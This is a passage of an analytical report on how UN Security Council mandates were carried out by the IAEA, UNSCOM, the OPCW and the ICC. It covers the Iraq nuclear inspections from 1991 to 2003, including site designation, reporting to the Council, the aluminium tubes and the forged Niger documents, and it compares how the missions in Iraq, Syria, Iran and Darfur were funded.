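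The Council's president issued a statement the same day condemning Iraq for keeping a joint IAEA and UNSCOM team out of a site that UNSCOM had designated. That evening the Council sent Blix, Ekéus and the UN's head of disarmament to Baghdad. They did not get the full cooperation they wanted, but on 7 July Iraq declared three methods of uranium enrichment and a small plutonium programme. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. It still denied that any of this was for weapons.

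Designation gave the inspectors a clear answer when Iraq questioned their right to be at a particular gate. It also turned a dispute at an army camp into a breach of a Council resolution, which the Council could then take up itself. But Iraq could still refuse them entry, and the delay after the first refusal gave it time to move the equipment. The team got its evidence by arriving without notice, watching the exits and using fast cars.

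The IAEA reported that its seventh team, in October 1991, visited several new sites that UNSCOM had designated, and that only one of them, a test site for high explosives at Al Hadre, might have been useful to the weapons programme. The visits show how much the IAEA's inspection time depended on choices that were formally UNSCOM's. They are not evidence that UNSCOM chose badly, because a search has to include places where there is nothing to find.

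### The sixth inspection, 22–30 September 1991

By September the inspectors had ample evidence of uranium enrichment but no conclusive evidence of what the uranium was for. The sixth team went to Baghdad to look for documents. David Kay, an American on the IAEA's staff, led its 44 members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dogged Nuclear Inspectors in Global Spotlight* (1991).

Governments with intelligence on Iraq told the Action Team about buildings in central Baghdad that the weapons project had used. Iraq had not declared the buildings, so under Resolution 687 the team could inspect them only if UNSCOM designated them. The team did not tell Iraq in advance where it was going.

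On 23 September the inspectors searched the Al Niqabat building, which housed the project's design centre, and found metal trunks full of technical reports. A first look through the reports left no doubt that Iraq had been trying to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials then took the trunks by force and returned them early the next morning with some of the papers removed, but several inspectors had already hidden documents in their clothes. One was a progress report on the Al Atheer plant for the first half of 1990. It identified the plant as the place where Iraq meant to develop and produce its weapons, and it gave the programme's code name, Petrochemical 3, or PC-3.

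The next day the team entered the Al Khairat complex, the headquarters of PC-3, and collected another large batch of papers. Iraqi guards refused to let the inspectors take the papers away. The inspectors stayed in the car park for four days rather than leave without them, while television crews broadcast the scene around the world.

This second collection was the less valuable of the two. Dillon and Baute write that the trunks from Al Niqabat held about 1,300 of PC-3's 1,574 technical reports, and Iraq had returned those before the standoff began. The papers from Al Khairat mainly helped the IAEA understand how Iraq had secretly bought equipment abroad. Thorne mentions that the mission also collected payrolls and organisation charts, which showed how large and well funded the programme was.

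Iraq's Permanent Representative to the UN objected to this kind of material in the *Letter dated 24 September 1991* (1991), telling the Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by copying the personal files of industrial staff. The Council's president replied through the press the same day. Although an IAEA team was holding the papers, he declared UNSCOM the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. His declaration went further than Resolution 687, in which UNSCOM's special power over nuclear work was to designate locations.

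Formally, Kay answered to the head of the Action Team and through him to Blix. During the standoff, however, the instructions and announcements that became public came from the UN side. Ekéus explained to reporters how the inspectors would copy the documents and send their film to Bahrain for developing. The guards withdrew after Kay and Iraqi officials signed an agreement on an inventory of the material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*. The UNSCOM chronology gives more weight to a warning from the Council's president that its members might take enforcement action. The two explanations are compatible, since the warning gave Iraq good reason to yield and the inventory gave it something in return.

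The inspectors' messages from the car park caused more lasting trouble. For the first two days, they used a satellite telephone to brief the US State Department on what the documents contained. UN officials in New York ordered them to stop when they found out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991). An UNSCOM spokesman confirmed the calls after the standoff ended. The Council got its own account later, in Blix's first report on the inspection, which he sent on 3 October and the United Nations issued on 8 October.

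The inspectors had practical reasons to call. They were under guard and the Iraqis might have seized the papers at any moment, so reading the contents out over the telephone would have preserved at least part of them. These reasons do not explain why they had to call one member state's foreign ministry instead of Vienna or New York. Control of its findings was the strongest part of the IAEA's position in Iraq, and its own team gave up that control for two days.

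Iraq's government took advantage of this, complaining to the UN about Kay's attitude and conduct in a letter that its Permanent Representative passed on that October. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, called Kay a CIA agent. The UN later apologised for the calls, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), but the accusation was still circulating the following summer, when Iraq was demanding that Americans leave the inspection teams.

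The sixth inspection was a success as an investigation. On 14 October Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on making weapons, and a week later it admitted that it had built Al Atheer for that purpose. Iraqi officials still maintained that the work was only preparation in case their leaders decided to build a bomb.

### What the Action Team achieved

Between May 1991 and July 1997 the Action Team carried out 30 inspection campaigns. Most of the destruction was over by November 1992. By Dillon and Baute's count, the team dealt with more than 2,500 items of equipment, over 500 tonnes of special aluminium alloys and about 80 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong steel used in centrifuges. It also supervised the demolition of the key technical buildings that had survived the war, chiefly at Al Atheer.

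Removing the weapons-usable material took longer. The IAEA shipped the unused fuel for one of Iraq's research reactors out of the country in November 1991. Used fuel is highly radioactive and much harder to move, and the last of it left for Russia in February 1994. By then Iraq no longer had any known material from which it could have made a bomb quickly.

The inspectors also worked out how close Iraq had come to producing uranium for a weapon. The programme had cost more than three billion dollars. Its two calutron plants, one nearly complete and the other still under construction, would together have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one weapon. Starting with slightly enriched uranium, they could have made more than three times as much. The centrifuge work was much further behind. Iraq had run a single advanced machine, which would have needed about a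 century to produce one kilogram of weapons-usable material from natural uranium.

After four years of inspections, the Action Team still did not know how far Iraq had got in designing a weapon or where it had based its centrifuge work. It found out in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq hurriedly invited the IAEA and UNSCOM to Baghdad, blamed Kamel for hiding information, and led the inspectors to a cache of documents at his chicken farm. It admitted that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from its reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. It also revealed that the centrifuge project had been at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad.

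The inspectors had suspected Rashdiya, and Kamel added little when they met him in Amman, but they needed a split in Iraq's ruling family to fill the gaps in their evidence. No division of work between the IAEA and UNSCOM would have changed that, because the people who held the missing evidence had orders not to share it. The papers from 1995, together with those from 1991, gave the IAEA an almost complete set of PC-3's technical reports. The IAEA then rejected Iraq's 74-page declaration, and over two years of discussion Iraq produced one of more than 2,000 pages, including appendices.

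By October 1997 Blix could report to the Council that the remaining questions would not prevent full monitoring. American-led investigators searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion and, according to Ekéus, confirmed that the inspectors had found and destroyed all the prohibited items by 1997.

### Who should choose the sites

Two of Ekéus's reasons for keeping designation away from the IAEA do not explain the rule the Council adopted. One was that the IAEA's governing bodies were slow, but the Council had already bypassed them by addressing Blix directly. The other was the risk of spreading knowledge about weapons, but the Action Team collected and analysed Iraq's weapon designs anyway.

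Ekéus's argument from sovereignty is better. In the preamble to Resolution 687, the Council affirmed UN member states' commitment to Iraq's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Ekéus argues in his SIPRI essay that this is why the Council made UNSCOM, and not the IAEA, politically responsible for opening undeclared sites to inspection.

Inspections in Iraq could have serious consequences, and someone had to take responsibility for them. The standoff in the car park brought the United States and Iraq close to an armed clash. The Council could threaten force and the IAEA could not, so there was a case for leaving the choice of sites to UNSCOM, which answered to the Council. This did not make the inspections less intrusive, but it gave the IAEA some protection. The agency could truthfully tell other member states that the right to enter undeclared sites in Iraq came from the Council and that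 a Council body had exercised it. Most of those states still relied on the IAEA for ordinary inspections and did not want the methods used in Iraq to become routine.

Dillon and Baute, giving their own views and not the IAEA's, do not attack UNSCOM by name, but the lessons they draw read like criticism of a divided task. They want the responsibilities of each body to be "precisely defined and devoid of ambiguity". They argue that governments should pass intelligence promptly to the people doing the work, because those who hold it may not be the best people to use it. They would leave technical operations to technical experts and military ones to soldiers. They also warn inspectors to use their right of access when they need it, and not as an end in itself.

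By their account, the IAEA did not believe Iraq's story in August 1995 that Kamel had hidden everything from his own government, but chose not to challenge it in case the new information stopped. This patience worked well with officials who had decided to talk, but it would have been little use at the gates of the military camps in 1991.

The difference in style ran through the Action Team itself, so the contrast between a cautious IAEA in Vienna and an aggressive UNSCOM in New York is too simple. The people who chased the convoy and hid papers in their clothes were on IAEA teams, under IAEA chief inspectors, and Dillon and Baute describe the hiding of the papers without disapproval. Having two headquarters made the difference harder to manage, because an inspector in difficulty could seek support from either, and in September 1991 some inspectors turned to Washington.

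Kay's complaint was mainly about information. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq* reports that he told the US Senate's foreign relations committee his teams could not have operated without intelligence from the United States and its allies. He said Iraq had bulldozed buildings and filed the serial numbers off equipment, and he wanted governments to share more of their intelligence. In the two most dramatic inspections of 1991, governments supplied the information that led to the site. The dispute over who designated sites therefore mattered less than it might seem, because Blix would have depended on the same governments to tell him where to look even if he had held that power.

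The formal rule may therefore have hindered the IAEA less than it appears. Dillon and Baute describe no occasion on which UNSCOM refused a site that the Action Team wanted, though they had every reason to mention one. The rule was still a risk, because if UNSCOM had refused or been slow, Blix would have had to report to the Council on a nuclear programme that he had no authority to look for. A safer rule would have let either body designate a nuclear site. UNSCOM could then still have opened sites on the Council's behalf, but it could not have kept the IAEA out of any.

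The IAEA's dependence on UNSCOM in everyday matters caused it more trouble. It relied on UNSCOM for transport and other support in Iraq, and the Council's statements often treated the two as a single operation. Iraq had little reason to distinguish between them when it was angry with one. The IAEA's work did not cause the crisis of December 1998, but its inspectors had to leave when UNSCOM decided to withdraw its staff before American and British air strikes, as the agency explained in a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

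The Action Team in Vienna outlasted UNSCOM, which UNMOVIC replaced in December 1999. UNMOVIC had to start again with a new name and a new chairman, while the Action Team continued under Baute, who had taken over a working team and its records when Dillon retired two months earlier.

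## Reporting the findings and judging compliance

The Action Team's findings in Iraq could lead to action only after they reached the Security Council. The team gave its results to the IAEA's Director General, who reported to the UN Secretary-General, who passed the report to the Council. The IAEA's Board of Governors was not part of this reporting line.

### From the Action Team to the Council

From April 1996, the Director General sent the Council a consolidated report every six months, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). He continued to do so from 1999 to 2002, when the agency had no inspectors in Iraq under its Council mandate and relied on satellite images and similar material.

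The Secretary-General's role was to pass documents to the Council. In *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General*, Annan (1997) asked the Council's president in two sentences to show members an attached letter from Mohamed ElBaradei, who had just succeeded Hans Blix as Director General. Notes of a briefing that the head of the Action Team had given the Council on 24 November were also attached. The Council could therefore hear from the person who ran the inspections as well as from the Director General, who signed the reports.

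The IAEA's member states received copies of the reports to the Security Council. *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) lists when the Board got each one. The report of 8 October 1997 reached the Board six weeks later, on 19 November, though later reports took two weeks or less. The General Conference had asked for an account of the year's work, and in August 1998 ElBaradei gave the Conference and the Board a summary of what he had already told the Council. Neither body could change a report that the Council already had. The Board could have told ElBaradei how to write the next one, but his summary mentions no such instruction.

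He did look to the Council for direction. After Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August 1998, he wrote to the Council's president that the agency was "awaiting instructions from the Council on how to proceed further". The phrase may have been only a courtesy, since the Statute bans seeking outside instructions. The president's reply offered support but gave no orders. Still, his wording suggests how far the Iraq work had moved from the Board's control.

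### Facts and findings

According to Dillon and Baute, the Council had asked the Director General to report progress on his tasks, but not on whether Iraq was complying. The IAEA therefore kept its reports to "facts and findings" and deliberately avoided "value judgements". The head of the Action Team repeated this position to the Council in November 1997, saying it was for the Council to determine whether the facts "might be interpreted favourably".

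The rule made sense because only the Council could lift its own demands on Iraq. Inspectors also cannot prove that small, easily hidden things do not exist, so someone has to decide how much doubt to tolerate, which depends on what one fears and what one is willing to give up. Blix called this decision a "policy judgement" in his October 1997 report.

That report was the rule's first serious test. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, reproduces the report's main findings. Blix had found no indications that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, had acquired any elsewhere, or still had a practical ability to make it. He had also found no significant discrepancies between Iraq's latest declaration and what the inspectors knew. But he said he could give "no absolute assurances" that the declaration was complete, because there was a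 remote possibility of undetected duplicate facilities.

He also wrote that the investigation of Iraq's past programme had "reached a point of diminishing returns", although the IAEA was not "closing the books". The first phrase is hard to class as a fact, because whether more searching is worth the effort depends on how much the remaining doubt matters, and Blix had left that question to the Council. An inspectorate probably cannot avoid such judgements, since it has to decide where to send its people next.

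The report listed five matters that Iraq had not cleared up, and the Action Team's head explained them in the November briefing:

- In May 1997 Iraq had mentioned a government committee, chaired by Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz, for reducing the effects of its treaty violation "to the minimum". It then denied that the committee had ever existed. The IAEA worried that such a committee might still be directing concealment.
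- Iraq had received offers of foreign help with its bomb programme. An official promised the IAEA his file on them, but the person responsible for it was repeatedly on holiday or sick, and Iraq finally said that the file had been destroyed.
- Iraq would not explain why Hussein Kamel, as it claimed, had hidden documents and equipment until 1995.
- It had not written a summary of what the programme had achieved. It feared that a summary would start new discussions, and offered to provide one after "the nuclear file is closed".
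- It had not fully described its post-war purchasing system, which the IAEA considered a minor matter.

Iraq circulated a response claiming that none of this needed further clarification. ElBaradei replied within days that Iraq had given no basis for that conclusion, and sent a team to Baghdad in December. Iraq then supplied the purchasing information and, by April 1998, an acceptable summary. It gave some details of one foreign offer, but nothing the IAEA could verify about Kamel's motives or the committee.

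### Why the oil embargo depended on the answer

Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi oil and other exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps in the resolution. The Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997) put Iraq's lost oil revenue at more than $100 billion by February 1997.

A favourable nuclear report was not enough to end the embargo, because the chemical, biological and missile work also had to be complete. But closing the nuclear file would have shown Iraq that cooperation brought results and increased the pressure on the United States over the other files. ElBaradei, writing in a personal capacity, tried to separate the issues in an article on the IAEA's website. He denied that the agency was about to give Iraq a "clean bill of health" and pointed out that monitoring would continue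 even if the Council lifted the embargo.

The wording of paragraph 22 favoured states that wanted to keep the embargo. It required the Council to agree that Iraq had finished, so a permanent member could block relief simply by saying that too much doubt remained, without disputing any finding.

### The dispute over closing the nuclear file, 1997–98

On 23 October 1997 the Council considered a critical report from UNSCOM and a draft resolution condemning Iraq for obstructing inspectors. Blix's report was not formally before the Council. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, complained that the draft's sponsors refused even to mention the IAEA's report, and said that the nuclear dossier could be "viewed as closed". The Council adopted the draft as Resolution 1134 by ten votes to none. China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained, according to the Congressional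 Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003).

The two inspection bodies disagreed more openly in April 1998. Diamond (1998) recounts in *UN Maintains Sanctions on Iraq As Security Council Split Grows* that the IAEA described reluctant but adequate cooperation, while UNSCOM reported "virtually no progress" in verifying disarmament. They differed partly because chemical and biological stocks are easier to hide than a uranium plant, and partly because they treated missing evidence differently. UNSCOM held that it could not report Iraq's obligations as fulfilled until Iraq proved that it had destroyed its weapons. The IAEA compared Iraq's account with its own picture of the programme, reported any gaps as uncertainty, and designed its monitoring on the assumption that Iraq still knew how to build a bomb.

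Russia proposed a resolution to close the nuclear file, with support from France and China. The Council set the resolution aside on 27 April, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The US ambassador, Bill Richardson, acknowledged some progress but said it was too early to close the file.

In May the United States and Russia reached a compromise, which the Council's president read out on the 14th. In the *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (1998), the Council said it intended to move the IAEA's resources to long-term monitoring once the Director General reported that Iraq had made the "necessary technical and substantive clarifications", including responses to "all IAEA questions and concerns". It asked for a status report by the end of July.

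This put ElBaradei in a difficult position, because the Council was asking him to certify that the answers were sufficient, which was very close to the verdict his agency had declined to give. The condition was also badly drafted, since an inspectorate doing its job keeps thinking of new questions, and Iraq might not have had the documents to answer the old ones. ElBaradei later told his member states that the IAEA had no evidence "to confirm or refute" Iraq's claim that no more papers existed to show it had abandoned the programme.

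Each side could cite parts of his July report. He reported no progress in finding documentary proof that Iraq had abandoned the programme, and he could not rule out hidden centrifuge parts or copies of weapons papers. He also reported no indications of remaining prohibited equipment or materials, and said the open questions did not prevent full monitoring. Richardson told reporters that the report made it "absolutely clear that Iraq has made no progress" (Diamond, *Iraqi Nuclear File Kept Open, New VX Concerns*). That was an exaggeration, since Iraq had delivered its summary of the programme that spring. On 29 July the United States and Britain stopped a second Russian draft (Jamestown Foundation, *Moscow, Washington at Odds Over Iraq Sanctions*, 1998).

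A week later Iraq suspended cooperation with both inspection bodies. In September the Council voted unanimously to hold no further reviews of the sanctions until Iraq reversed its decision. By the end of the year the inspectors had left, and the nuclear file had not been closed.

Some critics thought the IAEA had been too generous. The Federation of American Scientists' page *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* reports their complaint that the agency raised questions in October 1997 about weapon design, centrifuges and missing components, and never resolved them in later reports. This is a fair criticism of the reporting, because readers need to know whether inspectors have answered a question or merely stopped asking it. It is weaker as a criticism of the conclusion. ElBaradei wrote in April 2003 that by December 1998 there had been no unresolved disarmament issues in the nuclear area, only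 questions about the past. Richardson would have found such a plain statement much harder to use in July 1998.

The facts-only rule protected the IAEA's standing, since Russia and the United States both relied on its reports. But the Council still could not reach a decision, because its members disagreed about the embargo itself.

### The inspections of 2002–03

Under Resolution 1441, of November 2002, an unfavourable finding might help to start a war, whereas in 1998 a favourable one might have helped to end an embargo. The Council told the heads of the IAEA and UNMOVIC to report immediately any interference by Iraq and "any failure by Iraq to comply with its disarmament obligations", as the IAEA summarised it. This again came close to asking them to judge compliance, although the Council kept the job of assessing their reports. China, France and Russia put on record that the resolution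 excluded "any automaticity in the use of force".

Inspections resumed on 27 November. The IAEA's teams, which averaged 14 people, made 237 inspections at 148 locations before they left on 17 March 2003. Of those locations, 27 were new to them. Iraq let them into every site they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes. Interviews were harder to arrange. The IAEA spoke to 17 people of its own choosing, but only two agreed to talk in private without a tape recorder.

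ElBaradei briefed the Council on 19 December, 9 January, 27 January, 14 February and 7 March. By 9 January he could report "no evidence of ongoing prohibited nuclear or nuclear-related activities" (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, 2003). Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, was more guarded the same day, telling the Council only that he would have reported a "smoking gun" if he had found one. On 27 January ElBaradei also sent a written report directly to the Council's president and gave his view of how the inspections should proceed (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, 2003). By 14 February, he said, the work had moved from "reconnaissance" to investigation.

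The main technical dispute was about aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes, 81 millimetres across, and said they were for rockets. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Council on 5 February that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. He argued, among other things, that Iraq had demanded finer tolerances than a simple rocket needed.

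The IAEA brought in specialists in centrifuge manufacture and examined the history of the rocket project. ElBaradei presented the results on 7 March, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraq had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Its copies worked badly, and successive committees kept changing the specifications. Design papers, purchase records and minutes of meetings supported this account. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges, and that Iraq would have had great difficulty adapting them. He also told the Council that Iraq had broken UN sanctions by trying to buy such goods.

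The other claim was that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* recalls that the United States and Britain had made the allegation publicly. Several states gave the IAEA documents that appeared to support it. The inspectors compared the documents' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic". In his written report in April, he called them forged and cautioned that a forgery did not prove Iraq had never looked for uranium.

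ElBaradei said on 7 March that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Powell answered at the same meeting that the IAEA had been close to clearing Iraq in 1991 and had been wrong. Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, argued that the inspections were working and should continue. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on American television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had a record of underestimating Iraq.

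The agency's record before 1991 was poor, but the comparison with 2003 was weak. By then its inspectors were no longer limited to what Iraq declared, and they had twelve years of detailed knowledge of Iraq's programme. In appealing to history, neither man explained what was wrong with the IAEA's account of the tubes.

That night the US government advised ElBaradei to withdraw his inspectors, and he asked the Council's president for guidance, according to the United Nations. He later estimated that the IAEA would have needed another two to three months to give the Council credible assurance that Iraq had not revived the programme, though some doubt would have remained even then.

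### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The invasion allowed an unusually thorough check of the IAEA's reports. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, could question prisoners and read captured files. The inspectors had never been able to do either so freely.

Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it reported in 2004, found no evidence of concerted efforts to restart the nuclear programme after 1991, according to the Arms Control Association. He thought Saddam Hussein still had nuclear ambitions, but that Iraq's ability to pursue them was decaying. His team found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad, and learned that it had turned down a private offer to help it get some from the Congo. He also rejected the claim that the tubes showed a revived programme. In its final report, the group judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear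 weapons design since 1991.

ElBaradei had therefore been right on each of the main points, and US intelligence, which had judged in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, had been wrong. His caution was also justified. In June 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge project, gave American officials centrifuge parts and drawings that he had buried in his garden in 1991. ElBaradei had said in July 1998 that he could not rule out the existence of such items. Ekéus's claim in his SIPRI essay that the inspectors had found everything by 1997 is a little too strong. The phrase "no indications" was more accurate, since a few buried parts did not amount to a programme.

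### Choices in designing a reporting line

An agency can report to the Council alone or to its own governing board as well. Reporting on Iraq only to the Council was quick and kept the IAEA Board from bargaining over the text. But when the Council did not take up Blix's report in October 1997, no other body was responsible for acting on it. It would be better to send each report to both bodies at the same time, without giving the board a right to approve it. Later tasks moved towards reporting to both, as in the OPCW's monthly reports on Syria and the IAEA's parallel reports on Iran.

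It is harder to decide whether an agency should report only facts or also judge compliance. A Director General who declares a state compliant or non-compliant may in effect be deciding on an embargo or a war, and will soon lose the trust of half the Council. But if the agency only lists facts, each government can quote the ones that suit it. The IAEA's briefing of 7 March 2003 is a better model than its reports of 1998. ElBaradei said how likely each specific allegation was to be true and why, and left the consequences to the Council. The agency should also say which open questions could conceal a real capability and which are mainly of historical interest.

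For its part, the Council should say before the work starts which findings would be enough to show compliance, because in May 1998 it set a condition that Iraq could perhaps never have met. Even a clear standard will not help much if one permanent member can refuse to apply it.

The arrangement for Iraq worked well in protecting reports from editing. The Secretary-General forwarded them unchanged, and the Board saw them too late to change them. The remaining risk was that the Director General could soften the technical team's findings. Having the head of the Action Team brief the Council in person was a sensible safeguard, because members could ask what the inspectors themselves thought.

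The IAEA's influence in 2003 came mostly from publishing its findings. ElBaradei had no vote in the Council and could not stop the war, but he could state publicly that the Niger documents were false. If he had needed the consent of the states that supplied them, the finding might have stayed secret. An agency should therefore be free to publish its conclusions even when it must protect its sources. ElBaradei did both when he announced the finding without naming the governments concerned. The inspected state also needs a right of reply. Iraq used it in November 1997, but its unconvincing answer strengthened the IAEA's case.

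## Paying for, staffing and informing a Council task

The Security Council can give an agency a task but cannot approve the money for it. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the UN budget and divides the cost among member states. The members of a treaty agency do the same for their own organisation, usually long before anyone knows what the Council will ask for. A Council task therefore tends to arrive partway through a budget period, with no money set aside for it. The agency's head then has to find money, people and information at the same time, often from the same few governments.

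### Iraq: donations first, then oil

In Resolution 699, the UN Security Council made Iraq liable for the full cost of its own disarmament and encouraged other states to help in the meantime "in cash and in kind". But sanctions stopped Iraq from selling its oil, and Iraq refused a 1991 Council offer to let it sell some under UN control. The Council then turned to Iraqi money frozen abroad, which went into an escrow account under *Resolution 778 (1992)* to pay for the weapons work, as well as war compensation, the return of Kuwaiti property and half the cost of marking the border with Kuwait.

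UNSCOM's inspectors were soon short of money. Deseret News' *U.N. panel with important task of watching Iraq is nearly broke* (1993), relying on unnamed sources, put UNSCOM's spending by that December at nearly $80 million. Iraq had paid nothing, and Saudi Arabia had quietly given at least $30 million.

The United Nations put UNSCOM's cash costs at about $25–30 million a year and valued the aircraft, equipment and experts that governments lent at roughly twice that. Governments therefore supplied about two-thirds of UNSCOM's resources directly, and could take them back. The British government told Parliament in July 1995 that it had four people on UNSCOM inspections, seven at the Baghdad monitoring centre and four in New York (Hansard (1995)). Its support had cost £1.1 million in the previous financial year.

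Iraq began limited oil sales in December 1996 to pay for food and medicine under Resolution 986. The Council let UNSCOM draw its operating costs from the proceeds, and later gave UNMOVIC 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue. The inspectors no longer had to do most of their fund-raising, but the scheme had to be renewed every six months and, as the United Nations explained, needed Iraq's agreement as well as the Council's. Iraq had a strong reason to agree because it needed the imports. A state with nothing comparable to sell could not have financed its own inspection.

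The IAEA's Action Team relied on "support in cash and kind" from member states. Dillon and Baute estimated that full monitoring without this support would cost about $10 million a year, not counting the common services that UNMOVIC was to provide. The IAEA gave a similar figure in August 1999 and said that a full programme over the previous year or so would have included about 300 monitoring inspections, 50 inspections of other sites with useful equipment, 50 interviews and 500 environmental samples, as well as radiation surveys by road and air. Although the Council had made Iraq liable for the costs in 1991, Mohamed ElBaradei asked the Council in October 1998 for a secure long-term source of funds and was still asking the following summer.

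Dillon and Baute complain that poor funding frequently delayed both inspection bodies, and that UNSCOM's chairman spent far too much time raising money. They recommend giving a new task too many resources at first and cutting them back with experience. This is good advice in an emergency, when nobody knows how much there is to find, but donors rarely like to pay for spare capacity.

The last of the money went to membership dues that Iraq owed the IAEA, not to inspections. In November 2005, at Iraq's request, the Council transferred to the agency more than $2 million that it had set aside for UNMOVIC, according to Scoop's *At Iraq's Request, Security Council Transfers Funds To Nuclear Watchdog Agency* (2005).

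### Syria: trust funds with conditions

For Syria, the UN and the OPCW agreed at the start who would pay for what. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), Ban Ki-moon proposed that each organisation fund its own personnel and tasks. The UN would pay mainly from its regular budget, and he released $2 million at once from a provision for unforeseen spending. Both organisations would also open trust funds, which hold donations for a stated purpose.

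The OPCW ended up with two funds for its work in Syria, one for verification and a larger one for destruction. Thirty states and the European Union contributed, and by September 2015 the destruction fund had received just over €50 million, according to Trapp (2015), in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*. Governments also lent the ships that removed the chemicals and some of the plants that destroyed them. One tender for commercial destruction was worth twice what the OPCW normally spent on purchases in a year.

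Having many donors made the OPCW less dependent on any one of them, but each could attach its own conditions. Trapp, a consultant the OPCW hired to review the mission, found that donors set rules on what the agency could buy with their money, how it tracked the funds and what it reported back. The agency had to draw up new model agreements for donations while working to meet the Council's deadlines. Some of the work in Syria fell outside both the trust funds and the regular budget, so the OPCW paid for it from its general fund.

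Trapp thought that member states should provide extra money when they assign long extra tasks. In December 2015 the OPCW's members took a smaller step and set up a special fund for future missions, starting with unspent money from the 2013 budget. Such a fund is useful mainly because it exists before a request arrives, so the agency can pay for the first months of a task and has time to argue about who will pay for the rest.

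### Iran: from donations towards the regular budget

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the IAEA a task that might last fifteen years, and the agency estimated the cost before its Board of Governors agreed to the work. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2015) put the extra cost at €9.2 million a year. Of this, €3.0 million was for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and €6.2 million was for checking Iran's other commitments. Over fifteen years, checking those other commitments would cost €93 million at 2015 prices.

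All the additional money had to come from voluntary contributions until the end of 2016. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, planned to consult member states about the regular budget from 2017 onward. He also asked the Board to authorise the work "subject to the availability of funds", and it did. This condition meant that the agency was not committed to work it could not fund, but also that donors could slow the work by withholding money, without anyone voting to stop it. Amano told the Board that the special arrangement with Iran "would not serve as a precedent", according to World Nuclear News' *Amano seeks extra funding to manage Iran agreement*.

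Ten years later, members had moved more than half of the cost into the regular budget. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) put the annual cost at €10.4 million, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million. The money pledged would last only until the end of January 2026. This gradual shift is probably the best method tried so far. Donations let the agency start quickly, and the regular budget then spreads the cost over all member states, including those with no special interest in the result.

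### The International Criminal Court: a task with a ban on UN money

The Council treated another treaty organisation, the International Criminal Court, more harshly. The Court has its own members and budget, and its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets the Council refer situations to it. Article 115 of the treaty allows for the UN to help pay for such referrals if the General Assembly approves.

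When the Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court in Resolution 1593 (2005), it stated that the UN would pay none of the expenses. The court's members would pay them, along with any states that chose to contribute. The Council repeated the clause in Resolution 1970 (2011), when it referred Libya. The United States, which is not a member of the court, abstained on Darfur and warned that it might withhold money from organisations that departed from the clause.

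The clause is open to a legal objection, because the Charter gives decisions about UN expenses to the General Assembly, not the Council. The practical objection is that China, Russia and the United States, which don't belong to the court, could vote for an investigation, or let one go ahead, without paying for it. In December 2014 the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that she was suspending active investigations in Darfur and moving resources to other cases. Money was only part of the problem, since her main complaint was that the Council had done nothing to secure arrests, but the Council lost very little by letting the case stall.

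The IAEA's and the OPCW's agreements with the UN leave costs open to negotiation but do not guarantee any money.

| Task | Main sources of money | Known cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Frozen Iraqi assets and donations, then oil revenue | $25–30 million a year in cash, plus about twice that in kind | Depended on lenders, and later on Iraq's agreement to sell oil |
| IAEA monitoring in Iraq | Cash and help in kind from member states | About $10 million a year for full monitoring | No secure long-term source |
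| OPCW in Syria | Trust funds, the agency's own budget and help in kind | Just over €50 million in the destruction fund by September 2015 | Donors' conditions; some tasks left unfunded |
| IAEA in Iran | Donations, then partly the regular budget | €9.2 million a year in 2015; €10.4 million in 2025 | Pledges that ran for only months at a time |
| Criminal court, Darfur and Libya | The court's members and volunteers | Within the court's own budget | The Council barred UN money |

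### When states do not pay their dues

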